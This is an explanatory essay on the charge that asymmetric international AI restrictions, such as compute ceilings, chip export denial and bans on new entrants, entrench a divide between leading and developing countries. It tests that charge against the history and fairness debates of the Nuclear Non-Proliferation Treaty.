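# The charge that asymmetric AI restrictions entrench a divide between technological haves and have-nots

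## What the charge says and the terms it uses

Most proposals to limit advanced artificial intelligence would cover both countries that already have the technology and countries that do not. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. If Kenya signed, for example, it would have to stop anyone on its territory from training an AI model with more than a set amount of computation. This would affect Kenya little this year, because it has no company training AI models at the leading edge. But American and Chinese companies would go on using the larger models they had trained before the treaty. The United States and China would also be the only initial members of the treaty's governing council, each with a veto. If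 Kenya declined to sign, the treaty's members would, by default, refuse to sell it AI chips.

The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They want Kenya included because they think an AI much smarter than humans could kill everyone, wherever somebody builds it, so a limit with gaps would fail.

Critics charge that asymmetric AI restrictions entrench a divide between technological haves and have-nots, because leading countries keep what they have while the others sign away the chance to catch up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and finds that schemes run by a "club" of advanced states risk deepening global stratification, a complaint scholars also make about nuclear rules. Writers in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania,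 whose interests in AI differ) are often blunter. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's *Express Tribune*, describes American nuclear know-how as "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction", and predicts the same for AI.

The argument relies heavily on two precedents. The first is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, which recognises five nuclear powers and obliges every other member to do without nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* reports that Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, wants an AI equivalent; critics see the resemblance as the problem. The second precedent is economic. The economist Ha-Joon Chang argues that rich countries used tariffs and subsidies to grow, then pressed poorer countries to give up the same policies, "kicking away the ladder" they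 had climbed.

One proposed remedy is a grace period, meaning a fixed delay before a treaty obligation applies to a defined group of countries. An AI treaty could give developing countries later deadlines than rich ones, as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 did for phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

The charge now has practical relevance because in September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made commitments connected with a proposed slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses that slowdown.

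### What the limits would apply to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers using a mass of data until the model's outputs become useful. Anyone who has the parameters can then use the model by feeding in a question and computing an answer, which is called inference.

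Most proposed treaties would limit the training of AI systems but not their use. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, proposes that states prohibit large training runs but permit inference on existing systems, on the ground that those systems are not catastrophically dangerous. A country with no developer of its own could therefore keep using foreign models, but its access would depend on the models' owners and their governments. According to the *Express Tribune* essay, the US Commerce Department briefly moved to bar foreign nationals from two frontier systems in 2026 before restoring access at the end of June.

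Open-weight models reduce that dependence. Their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. *An Open Door*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Llama and Mistral as examples. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and would forbid only large amounts of further training on such models.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls total training compute a key determinant of what a large model can do. It is a rough proxy for capability because better methods get more out of each operation. Regulators like it anyway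 because they can estimate it before a training run starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished model will be able to do.

The compute comes from specialised chips. Scher and colleagues use Nvidia's H100 as their reference chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take roughly a week to perform 10^22 operations, or two years to perform 10^24. Very few firms can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the factories need. Governments can count chips and withhold them. The chips are also spread very unevenly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute.

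### Three forms of restriction

An asymmetric restriction is a rule that limits some countries' access to a technology more than others', whether in its wording or in its effect. The rules that critics attack as asymmetric work in quite different ways.

A compute ceiling limits the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24, with approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The same limit applies in the United States and Kenya, but the leading developers keep their older models. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling, and no newcomer could lawfully train another from scratch. Yet a low ceiling also makes it cheap to train the largest model still allowed. If sixteen H100s need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, then about 400 need a month, and at 2025 prices those 400 chips cost about $12 million, before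 electricity, data and staff. Many governments that could never finance a frontier laboratory could find that sum.

How high the limit is set therefore matters a great deal. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a state that starts far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit, which puts it on roughly equal footing with the leaders. But Finke assumes a much higher limit, near the scale of current frontier training. Reaching it would take something like a gigawatt-scale data centre, which few countries could build. Even if a state matched the leaders' compute, they would keep the advantage of their experience and unpublished methods.

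Supply denial means refusing to sell or license chips, models or know-how to particular countries. The excluded country has promised nothing and is free to build whatever it can, but it cannot buy from the suppliers, who keep full access themselves. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule, since withdrawn, that sorted the world into 18 close allies, a group of adversaries that included China and Russia, and everyone else, with national restrictions on buying advanced chips. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) said the rule implied a two-tiered world order, but doubted that the rule would work.

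Denial can also be conditional. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that accept safety rules and inspection may buy the best chips in quantity. The paper concedes that people may criticise the scheme, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for creating an unfair divide, but replies that exclusion need not last, because a country that comes into compliance can ask for reassessment. Conditions can also concern a country's ties to a rival power rather than safety. In August 2026 Reuters reported on an internal draft under which Washington would exclude countries from its AI coalition if they also joined China's rival framework (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026).

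A ban on new entrants is the harshest asymmetric restriction. A treaty of this kind might let the two or three states whose companies now train the largest models keep developing them, and forbid all other states ever to start. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has roughly this structure. The closest AI proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which would place a worldwide moratorium on training models above a compute threshold, except at one multinational facility. Today's leading companies would also lose their position, so the privilege would pass to the consortium's members.

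Real drafts mix these forms. Scher and colleagues combine a ceiling for all with supply denial for non-members, and they come close to banning new entrants from chip-making. Members could buy chips from one another with a presumption of approval, but each sale of chip-making equipment would need the consent of every council member, at first the United States and China. Under this treaty, Kenya could buy chips for a monitored data centre, but it could import the machines for a chip factory only if both Washington and Beijing agreed.

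Grace periods suit some of the three forms of restriction better than others. Under a ceiling, a delay lets latecomers train models for some years that rich countries may not, though they may be unable to afford it. Under supply denial, the excluded country has no duty to postpone, so the useful concession would be continued sales. Delaying a ban on new entrants encourages countries to enter before it takes effect, which defeats the ban if any do.

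### Four claims and the evidence for each

The charge bundles together four claims:

1. Inequality: the restriction falls more heavily on some countries than on others.
2. Causation: the restriction creates the gap between countries, or widens it.
3. Permanence: the gap becomes permanent.
4. Injustice: the result is unjust, or the way it came about is illegitimate.

In the strict sense, a rule entrenches a lead when it preserves the lead for the long term and the lead would have ended sooner without the rule. A gap that would have stayed open anyway is a serious problem, but the rule did not entrench it.

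The claim of inequality is the easiest to check. Much of the evidence is in the treaty texts and export rules, read together with facts about who was able to do what they prohibit. The claim will often be true, but it proves less than critics sometimes suppose.

The gap in AI resources already exists, and no AI treaty caused it. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* cites a figure that puts the price of one Nvidia A100, a chip older than the H100, at 75% of Kenya's annual GDP per head. In a study of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, 1% had such processors on their premises, and 95% worked on ordinary laptops or free cloud tools. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) adds the cost of training, the scarcity of data centres, the emigration of researchers and poor connectivity, with only 27% of people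 in low-income countries online. A ceiling could affect countries unequally without widening this gap, but it could widen it a good deal if Kenya were about to catch up. The existing gap therefore neither proves nor refutes the causation claim. Testing that claim would require comparing gaps before and after a control took effect, or comparing countries that lost access to a technology with similar countries that kept it.

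A restriction can cause a divide without making it permanent. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country cut off from new ones falls behind quickly, but it can also recover quickly once sales resume. It may also build its own industry, though the Secure Chips proposal says that would take years if not decades. Under a treaty, how long the divide lasts depends largely on how the limits end. Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens an agreement's limits once it is met, and found that none of the earlier arms and environmental treaties surveyed set criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Scher and colleagues do list possible conditions, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems, but they say the halt could last decades. The evidence on whether a divide would be permanent consists of such clauses, the long record of older treaties, and calculations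 of how fast a latecomer could close the gap with and without the restriction.

The injustice claim is partly independent of all this. A ceiling that did Kenya no harm and expired in five years might still be illegitimate if Kenya had no vote on it. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, objects that the world outside the two leading powers has little say over the technology, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of verification systems that the Global South "can use but cannot govern". Conversely, someone could accept that a rule is unequal and makes a gap permanent but still defend it because it averts a danger that would also fall on Kenyans. Government statements and opinion surveys can establish whether the excluded countries object and on what grounds, but deciding whether they are right to object requires moral argument.

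## Arguments over whether unequal rules can be fair

The dispute over whether some countries may keep a dangerous technology while others do without it is older than modern AI, and its fullest version concerns nuclear weapons. India declined to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and in May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. Jaswant Singh, then a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended the tests that autumn in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), an article in the journal *Foreign Affairs*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

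1. Every nation's security interests are equally legitimate.
2. The five recognised nuclear powers insist on keeping their weapons, so they evidently believe that the weapons deter attack.
3. If nuclear weapons deter attacks on those five, they would deter attacks on India too.
4. The treaty allows the five to keep nuclear weapons and forbids everyone else to have them, though no relevant difference separates the two groups.
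5. The division is therefore arbitrary, and a fair rule would either disarm everyone or give everyone equal security.

The treaty recognises states as nuclear powers if they had exploded a device before 1967, a cutoff that makes the charge of arbitrariness easy to understand. Singh's conclusion leaves two options, and India said it preferred universal disarmament before it took the other. Singh also complained that the inequality had become permanent. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which he thought legitimised the five arsenals for ever.

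Singh's term "nuclear apartheid" covered protection by nuclear weapons as well as possession of them. Many countries without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and South Korea, had an American nuclear guarantee, while Africa and southern Asia had no guarantee from anyone. AI rules can produce the same three layers: countries that have the technology, countries favoured by those that have it, and the rest. The American chip rule of January 2025 favoured 18 close allies, most of which had no leading AI company.

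In a 2001 article, the political scientist Shampa Biswas accepted that the phrase "nuclear apartheid" points to a real hierarchy among states, but she distrusted its use by a Hindu nationalist government that practised exclusion at home. In her later book *Nuclear Desire*, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, she argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons distract attention from a global order that serves powerful states and harms the most vulnerable people. She calls for abolishing the weapons. Her work is a warning against treating a government's grievance as its people's. If an AI treaty exempted a poor country from some limit, the gain might go to its security services rather than its public.

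Gary Bass, a historian of international politics, is more critical of Singh's kind of reasoning. His *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020) reviews six arguments that governments have used for acquiring the bomb and finds most of them badly flawed. He thinks self-defence and supreme emergency are the most convincing, which leaves consistency, roughly Singh's argument, among the weaker ones. But he also argues that much of the case against new arsenals applies to the old ones, so the existing nuclear powers have a duty to work towards disarmament. On this view, inconsistency is a better reason for the five to disarm than for a sixth country to arm. If training a very large AI model is too dangerous to allow in Kenya, it is presumably too dangerous in California. A compute ceiling would apply in both places, at least to future models, while a ban on new entrants would let existing developers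 continue.

### When an inequality might be acceptable

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the opposing case in his essay "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (1985). In the Taipei Times in 2005, he wrote that impartial countries could accept unequal possession of nuclear weapons if the owners met certain conditions. They would have to keep the weapons only for self-defence and take special steps to make their use less likely. They would also have to use them to help preserve the independence of all states, not to build empires, and cut their arsenals as political conditions permitted. Nye thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came close to reflecting these conditions.

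Singh had asked why deterrence should work in the West and fail in India. One answer, following Nye's reasoning, is that the danger grows as more countries have nuclear weapons. Each new arsenal adds another chance of an accident, may prompt a neighbour to build one too, and gives terrorists another place to get a weapon. This argument does not assume that Indians are less careful than Americans. Nye also argues that a government cannot treat the bomb as its own business, because people in other countries bear part of the risk and are entitled to reject it.

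This argument works well against a sixth arsenal but doesn't explain why the first five should be allowed. Indians bear part of the risk from American and Russian weapons, so by the same principle they could reject those too. Nye replies that the past can't be undone. If all countries agreed to disarm, some might cheat, and the successful cheaters would most likely be secretive dictatorships. This reply is about what is feasible and gives the five no better right to their weapons than any other country, so his case depends heavily on whether they meet his conditions.

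The conditions are hard to apply to AI. A nuclear missile earns its owner no money, so a state can promise to keep it for self-defence. Companies sell frontier AI to whoever will pay, and the same model can write software, help design drugs and assist an army. A country that kept its AI for self-defence alone would give up most of the value of its lead. An excluded country would lose income as well as military standing, so it could reasonably ask for more in return than the non-nuclear states did.

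Another American political scientist, Nina Tannenwald, puts more weight on time. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, she accepts that international rules may treat states unequally if the inequality has a principled basis. In the nuclear treaty, that basis was a bargain in which most states would do without the weapons, the five nuclear powers would pursue disarmament, and everyone would have access to civilian nuclear technology. William Walker, a scholar quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, described the five powers' possession of the weapons as a "temporary trust". Tannenwald writes that the end of the inequality may be a long way off, but it has to be in view. Many non-nuclear states no longer see an end, and believe that a treaty meant to transform the world has come to manage the status quo.

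Tannenwald also objects to how unequally compliance is monitored. Non-nuclear states must accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, while inspection of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states is voluntary and covers a tiny fraction of what they have. No institution monitors disarmament. An AI treaty would repeat this fault if inspectors counted the chips in Kenya but let the United States and China report their own without checks.

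Harald Müller, who directed the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, notes in a commentary for the Hiroshima Report (2013) that developing countries are shut out of the "exporter clubs", such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, that decide the terms of trade in nuclear technology. These countries also dispute how much technical help they should get, how it should be weighed against non-proliferation, and whether suppliers should allocate it by need or on market terms. Müller thinks that consulting outsiders, or admitting a few of them, can only partly reduce their resentment. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty would create a similar club, a governing council with two members at first.

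Writers disagree over whether any of this affects what states do. Müller believes it does, because people who feel cheated become angry and stop cooperating. In *Between Power and Justice* he says the nuclear powers' refusal to disarm destroys the treaty's legitimacy. But Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, suspects in *Haves and Have-Nots* (2011) that some talk of unfairness is a cynical excuse for seeking the bomb. The treaty has also survived decades of complaint. Tannenwald answers that states with no interest in the bomb make the same complaints, and that they have refused tougher inspections and tighter rules on leaving the treaty.

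Tannenwald's answer rules out the idea that fairness is merely a cover for wanting nuclear weapons, but it does less to rule out other motives. A government that finds inspections expensive will also be tempted to call them unfair, and diplomats' speeches, on which she relies heavily, cannot show which reason came first. She acknowledges that security and economic interests may play a part. Müller's comparison of two disputes helps somewhat. Western states settled their own disputes over export controls and stricter inspections, but the same disputes between the West and developing countries blocked new measures. He attributes this to a wider "justice gap" between North and South, though the reason could also be that allies settle disputes more easily.

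### What a grace period can and cannot repair

The nuclear dispute yields four tests for whether an inequality is justified. Nye's test is that the restricted countries must benefit. He, Bass and Tannenwald all want the privileged countries to have duties. Tannenwald and Walker demand a way out, and the demand for a voice comes mainly from Müller.

| Test | What an AI treaty would need | Does a grace period supply it? |
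|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the restricted countries | A real reduction in danger, and access to useful AI | Partly, if they can afford to use the extra time |
| Duties on the privileged countries | Limits on the leaders, with equal inspection | Yes, while the delay lasts |
| A way out | An end date, or a relaxation condition that states can actually meet | No |
| A real voice | Votes for restricted countries on the terms and their enforcement | No |

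Among unequal rules, a grace period does best at placing duties on the privileged, because the limits bind the leaders during the delay and leave the latecomers free. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did the reverse. Non-nuclear states gave up nuclear weapons on joining, while the five nuclear-weapon states promised to negotiate disarmament.

The benefit is more doubtful. If Kenya had ten years in which it could train models above Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, it would still have to find the chips, engineers and money. If it found them, the exemption would bring back the danger the treaty was meant to remove. Damage to the ozone layer builds up with each tonne emitted, so a treaty can tolerate some late emitters. But if a single AI system could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, even one exempt project is too many. Companies from the restricted countries would also have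 a strong motive to move to Kenya.

Delay is much safer for duties that apply to less dangerous work. A treaty could, for example, give poor countries extra years to set up the offices that approve and monitor training runs below the ceiling. The extra time would save them some money but hardly help them catch up.

When a grace period expires, latecomers lose their exemption and the leaders keep whatever advantage remains. The excluded countries could look forward to an end to the restrictions only if there were a further clause, such as a condition that loosens the limits for everyone. A grace period also doesn't give these countries a vote on the terms. The United States and China could draft the grace period, choose the number of years and present it to Kenya as a finished offer.

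### Equal wording and unequal effect

Singh's complaint may also apply to compute ceilings, though a defender might object that a ceiling names no privileged states. Singh made the same complaint about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and forbids nuclear test explosions by any member. The five nuclear powers had by then carried out more than 2,000 tests, and they could go on using what they had learned. Singh said that the treaty ratified the status quo.

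The same reasoning applies to a compute ceiling, which lets the leaders keep their older models but stops newcomers from training equivalents. As long as the old models stay useful, the gap that existed when the ceiling took effect lasts until the ceiling is lifted. A ceiling whose text treats everyone equally still entrenches the lead if a newcomer would otherwise have caught up.

Most of this is hard to dispute, but its weak point is the assumption that a newcomer would otherwise have caught up. A ceiling also stops the leaders, who would otherwise have spent those years training much larger models. It leaves Kenya closer to them than it would have been if Kenya was falling further behind every year, and holds Kenya back only if it was gaining on them. The argument shows how an equal rule could entrench a lead, but doesn't establish whether a particular rule does.

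The leaders also do not have sole use of the old models. Some are open-weight, and a Kenyan company that has downloaded one can keep running it. The gap in chips is harder to close. Running a model takes computing power, so even if every country had the same models, those with the most chips could run far more copies. A limit on training does not change that advantage, which is large for the United States.

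A treaty could partly address this by covering models that already exist. It might require those in the lead to retire their largest models, or to give every member access to them on published terms. The companies would lose revenue, and sharing a powerful model carries its own risks. But if a treaty requires neither step, its equal wording is a weak defence against the charge of unfairness.

### Whether a shared danger gives the excluded a reason to consent

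Ford answers the charge of unfairness more directly. He writes that nobody before had a weapon that might destroy humanity, and that on that scale "non-catastrophe entirely trumps" the question of who has what. An essay in *Fighting Proliferation* similarly defends the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the grounds that countries with and without the bomb both gain from a lower risk of accidental nuclear war, or of a "catalytic" war, in which a third party draws the great powers into fighting each other. On this reading, that gain would justify even discriminatory inspections, and the nuclear powers need not offer the others technology in return for their agreement.

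Rewritten for AI, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm the restricted countries as well as the leaders.
2. The restriction makes such a catastrophe substantially less likely.
3. The added safety is worth more to the restricted countries than what they give up.

They therefore have reason to consent, even if the leaders give up less. How strong that reason is depends on the size of the danger, as a crude calculation shows. Suppose the restriction deprives Kenya of 2% of everything it values, and a catastrophe would destroy all of it. Kenya then gains by consenting if the restriction lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. A government that shares Scher and colleagues' fears will easily believe that it does. One that puts the total risk at one in a thousand will refuse, because no restriction could then lower the risk by that much.

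Even if the premises are true, a treaty that prevents a catastrophe can still be unfair. A drowning man has good reason to accept rescue even if the rescuer demands his house in return, but the demand is unfair if the rescuer could have saved him for nothing. Similarly, many different treaties might prevent the same catastrophe, including some in which the leading countries would pay for inspections, share access to their models and give other countries a vote. The danger is a reason to prefer any of these treaties to none, but that doesn't justify choosing the one that suits the leading countries best. It can show that a treaty passes the test of benefit, but not that it passes the other three.

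Nye's principle about risks to third parties further weakens the leaders' case. Kenyans are third parties to the AI projects now under way in the United States and China. If those projects endanger everyone, Kenyans are entitled to object, and the leaders owe restraint whether or not Kenya offers anything in exchange. Ford's view is partly compatible with this, since he accepts that whether anyone should have nuclear weapons is a real moral question and denies only that fairness has much to do with it.

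He might add that there is no time to haggle over terms if the danger is close. But unfair terms can also make a treaty less effective. Müller argues that resentment divides the nuclear treaty's members after someone breaks the rules, when they most need unity. Tannenwald gives an example from outside the treaty. The United States agreed to civilian nuclear trade with India, although India kept its bombs, and exporting countries waived their own rules to permit it. Pakistan asked for the same exception and, when it did not get one, blocked negotiations on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, citing the discrimination. Pakistan also had military reasons, so the unfairness may not have been decisive. Still, someone who cares only about preventing disaster would have to consider such effects.

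### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that fair rules are those people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in society. Governments know which country they govern, but early in a technology race they may not know who will win it. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager, who have proposed an AI regime modelled on the nuclear one, apply Rawls's idea to AI, arguing that states accept fair rules more readily while the winner is still unknown.

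Suppose, for example, that two states are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race will cost each of them 10. If their chances are even, each can expect 40 after the cost, so both would do better to call off the race and take 50 each. If one state instead has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 80 from the race and will refuse any split that gives it less. The other state can expect nothing from the race and would have to settle for 20 or less. With these figures, the favourite will reject an equal split once its chance of winning exceeds 60%.

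Nuclear diplomacy followed this pattern. Nye imagines states debating in 1939 whether the United States should invent the bomb, and thinks they might have said all should have it or none. He adds that they might have decided otherwise had they known Hitler would get it. When states negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, five countries already had the bomb, and negotiators built the rules around them.

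AI may have passed the same point. American and Chinese companies train the largest models, and everyone who would negotiate the rules knows the American share of computing power. A danger to everyone could make a bargain possible again. If the race in the example also had a one-in-three chance of ruining the prize for both states, and the favourite believed this, it would expect only 50 and could accept an equal split.

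The example also has only two racers, and Kenya was not one of them. Ten years ago, everybody knew that Kenya had almost no chance of building the first frontier model. An early agreement between the likely winners might have been fair to both of them but no better for Kenya than a late one.

Nobody knows which countries will have the chips and engineers in twenty years. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree now on how a halt would end and who would share in what followed than on who has to stop training this year.

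## The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. Its proposal to the United Nations, known as the Baruch Plan, would have given an international authority control of the world's uranium and a monopoly on every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. But the United States would have destroyed its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its bomb project first, and American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the stockpile was gone.

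The Soviet Union refused the plan because, according to Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, it saw an attempt to cement American dominance. They warn that an AI proposal that locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also reviews, blame other things as well, including growing Cold War hostility, secrecy and American domestic politics, so it is doubtful that fairer terms would have saved the plan. The Soviet Union was also in a position to refuse, since it had spies inside the American project and tested its own bomb in 1949.

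The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) succeeded two decades later. Boudreaux and colleagues think it succeeded because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Fairness plays no part in this explanation. Most of the countries the treaty excluded were much weaker than the Soviet Union of 1946 and had no bomb project to protect.

On paper, states that renounced nuclear weapons under the treaty got help with civilian nuclear technology in return. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would receive help with reactors, medicine and research and accept checks that they were not using it to make weapons. Hymans (2011) traces the idea from Eisenhower's speech into the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes and inspects civilian nuclear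 technology, and from there into the NPT.

### Two classes and a date in the past

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes the official text of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make or accept them. Neither article limits the number or quality of weapons the nuclear-weapon states may build.

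Article IX(3) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, 18 months after the cut-off. Using a past date had the practical advantage that no government could rush to test a bomb before the deadline, but it also meant that no other country could ever qualify.

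A country's status under the treaty depends on when it first tested a nuclear weapon, not when it joined. France and China did not join until 1992 but still entered as nuclear-weapon states. South Africa had secretly built nuclear bombs, but it had to dismantle them and joined in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India first tested in 1974, too late to qualify, so it too could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. A country can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, as North Korea did in 2003, but withdrawing does not make it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty.

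The excluded countries also cannot vote themselves in. An amendment needs a majority of all members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's board. China alone could block a proposal by Kenya to move the cut-off date, even if the other 190 members agreed to it.

The treaty also defines the obligations of non-nuclear states much more precisely than what they get in return. Those that joined at the start had to begin negotiating an inspection agreement within 180 days, and the agreement had to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. Article VI, on disarmament, obliges all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date", but it sets no deadline or warhead limit and doesn't provide for inspections. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises "the fullest possible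 exchange" of equipment and information, with consideration for developing areas, but doesn't specify how much help any state should get.

Article V contains the treaty's most precise promise of a benefit. Non-nuclear states were to receive the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for digging harbours and canals, and the price would exclude the cost of research and development. No state took up the offer, and the technology turned out to be useless.

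Many governments saw the imbalance at the time. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty in 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it and 21 countries abstained, according to the roll call that the IAEA published. The abstainers included 13 African countries, India, Brazil and Argentina. Of the 25 countries that opposed the treaty or abstained, only India is still outside it. Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only other states that never joined.

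The treaty's near-universal membership does not mean that its members agree the terms are fair. Kenya gave up very little by joining, since it had no prospect of building a bomb, and it gained some safety from its neighbours' promises. Staying out would have made it harder to buy nuclear technology and would have invited suspicion. Similar reasons would probably lead many countries to join an unequal AI treaty, particularly if non-members could not buy chips. Wide membership would then show that an unequal treaty can attract and keep members, but it would be a poor answer to the charge of injustice.

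### What became of the promised technology

The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes peaceful nuclear technology as part of a system of rewards for countries that give up the bomb. Within a few years of the treaty's start, the countries selling that technology began to add conditions.

Supplier countries tightened their nuclear export rules in response to India's 1974 test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on an assurance of peaceful use. Canada suspended its supply agreements. Seven supplier countries began meeting in 1975 and had agreed on a list of controlled exports by 1977; they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A 1978 American law added restrictions. India had never joined the NPT, but the new rules also affected countries that had joined and kept their promises. Those countries had no vote on the rules, and most of them resented the change.

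Pakistani writers have a particular grievance about the Symington and Pressler amendments, two American laws that penalised Pakistan for its nuclear programme. Zeeshan Ahmad cites them in the *Express Tribune* essay that likens American nuclear know-how to a lease. The laws show how severely Washington could punish a country, but they are weak evidence that the treaty's promise failed, because Pakistan had not joined the treaty and was building a bomb.

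India's later treatment is better evidence for the critics. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had required non-nuclear buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. In September 2008 it exempted India, which opened its civilian reactors but not its military ones. India thus gained access to nuclear trade while keeping its bombs, whereas Brazil and Argentina had renounced the bomb to get the same access. So a country can get around the rules, even if it can't become one of the treaty's recognized nuclear-weapon states. But small countries can't expect the same offer, because India was a huge potential market and Washington wanted it as a partner against China.

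Civil nuclear power has spread less widely than was hoped in 1953. About thirty countries generate electricity from it, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) puts its share of the world's energy at less than 10%. The suppliers' restrictions probably explain only a small part of this limited spread. A reactor costs billions of dollars and needs a large electricity grid. Italy and Germany closed all their nuclear plants, although they could buy whatever nuclear technology they wanted.

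The benefits also extend beyond electricity. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme pays for equipment and training in fields such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. Christopher Ford, by then an American assistant secretary of state, told an IAEA conference that the non-proliferation regime benefits the developing world through such work (Ford (2018), in *Nuclear Technical Cooperation*). He was defending his government's policy. A radiotherapy machine in a country that had none is still a real gain, though it falls well short of the "fullest possible exchange".

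One reason for the suppliers' caution is that help with peaceful nuclear technology can also help a country build a bomb. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) tested this with data on the IAEA's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were substantially more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and that the difference was statistically significant. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from spent fuel, both of which can also produce material for bombs. Brown and Kaplow argue that the help makes a weapons programme cheaper, but governments that already wanted a bomb may also have asked for this kind of help.

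*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats.

Other scholars disagree. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Such a programme attracts monitoring and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller adds that the fear of proliferation may have prompted policies that helped prevent it. Hymans argues that civil nuclear cooperation can even set a weapons programme back. His main case is Yugoslavia, where foreign training and contacts helped nuclear scientists to emigrate.

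These findings can be partly reconciled, because Miller studies energy programmes as a whole while Brown and Kaplow's result concerns one sensitive kind of aid. A country can run an imported reactor on imported fuel without learning how to enrich uranium. If that explains the difference, the treaty's two promises conflict most sharply over help that would make a latecomer independent of its suppliers, while help that keeps it dependent is safer to give. An AI treaty could easily develop the same pattern, with generous access to finished medical software and very little help with training large models.

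### How much the treaty itself held countries back

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five the treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. In the early 1960s many people expected far more. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. But that alone doesn't show that the treaty limited their spread, since most members may never have wanted them.

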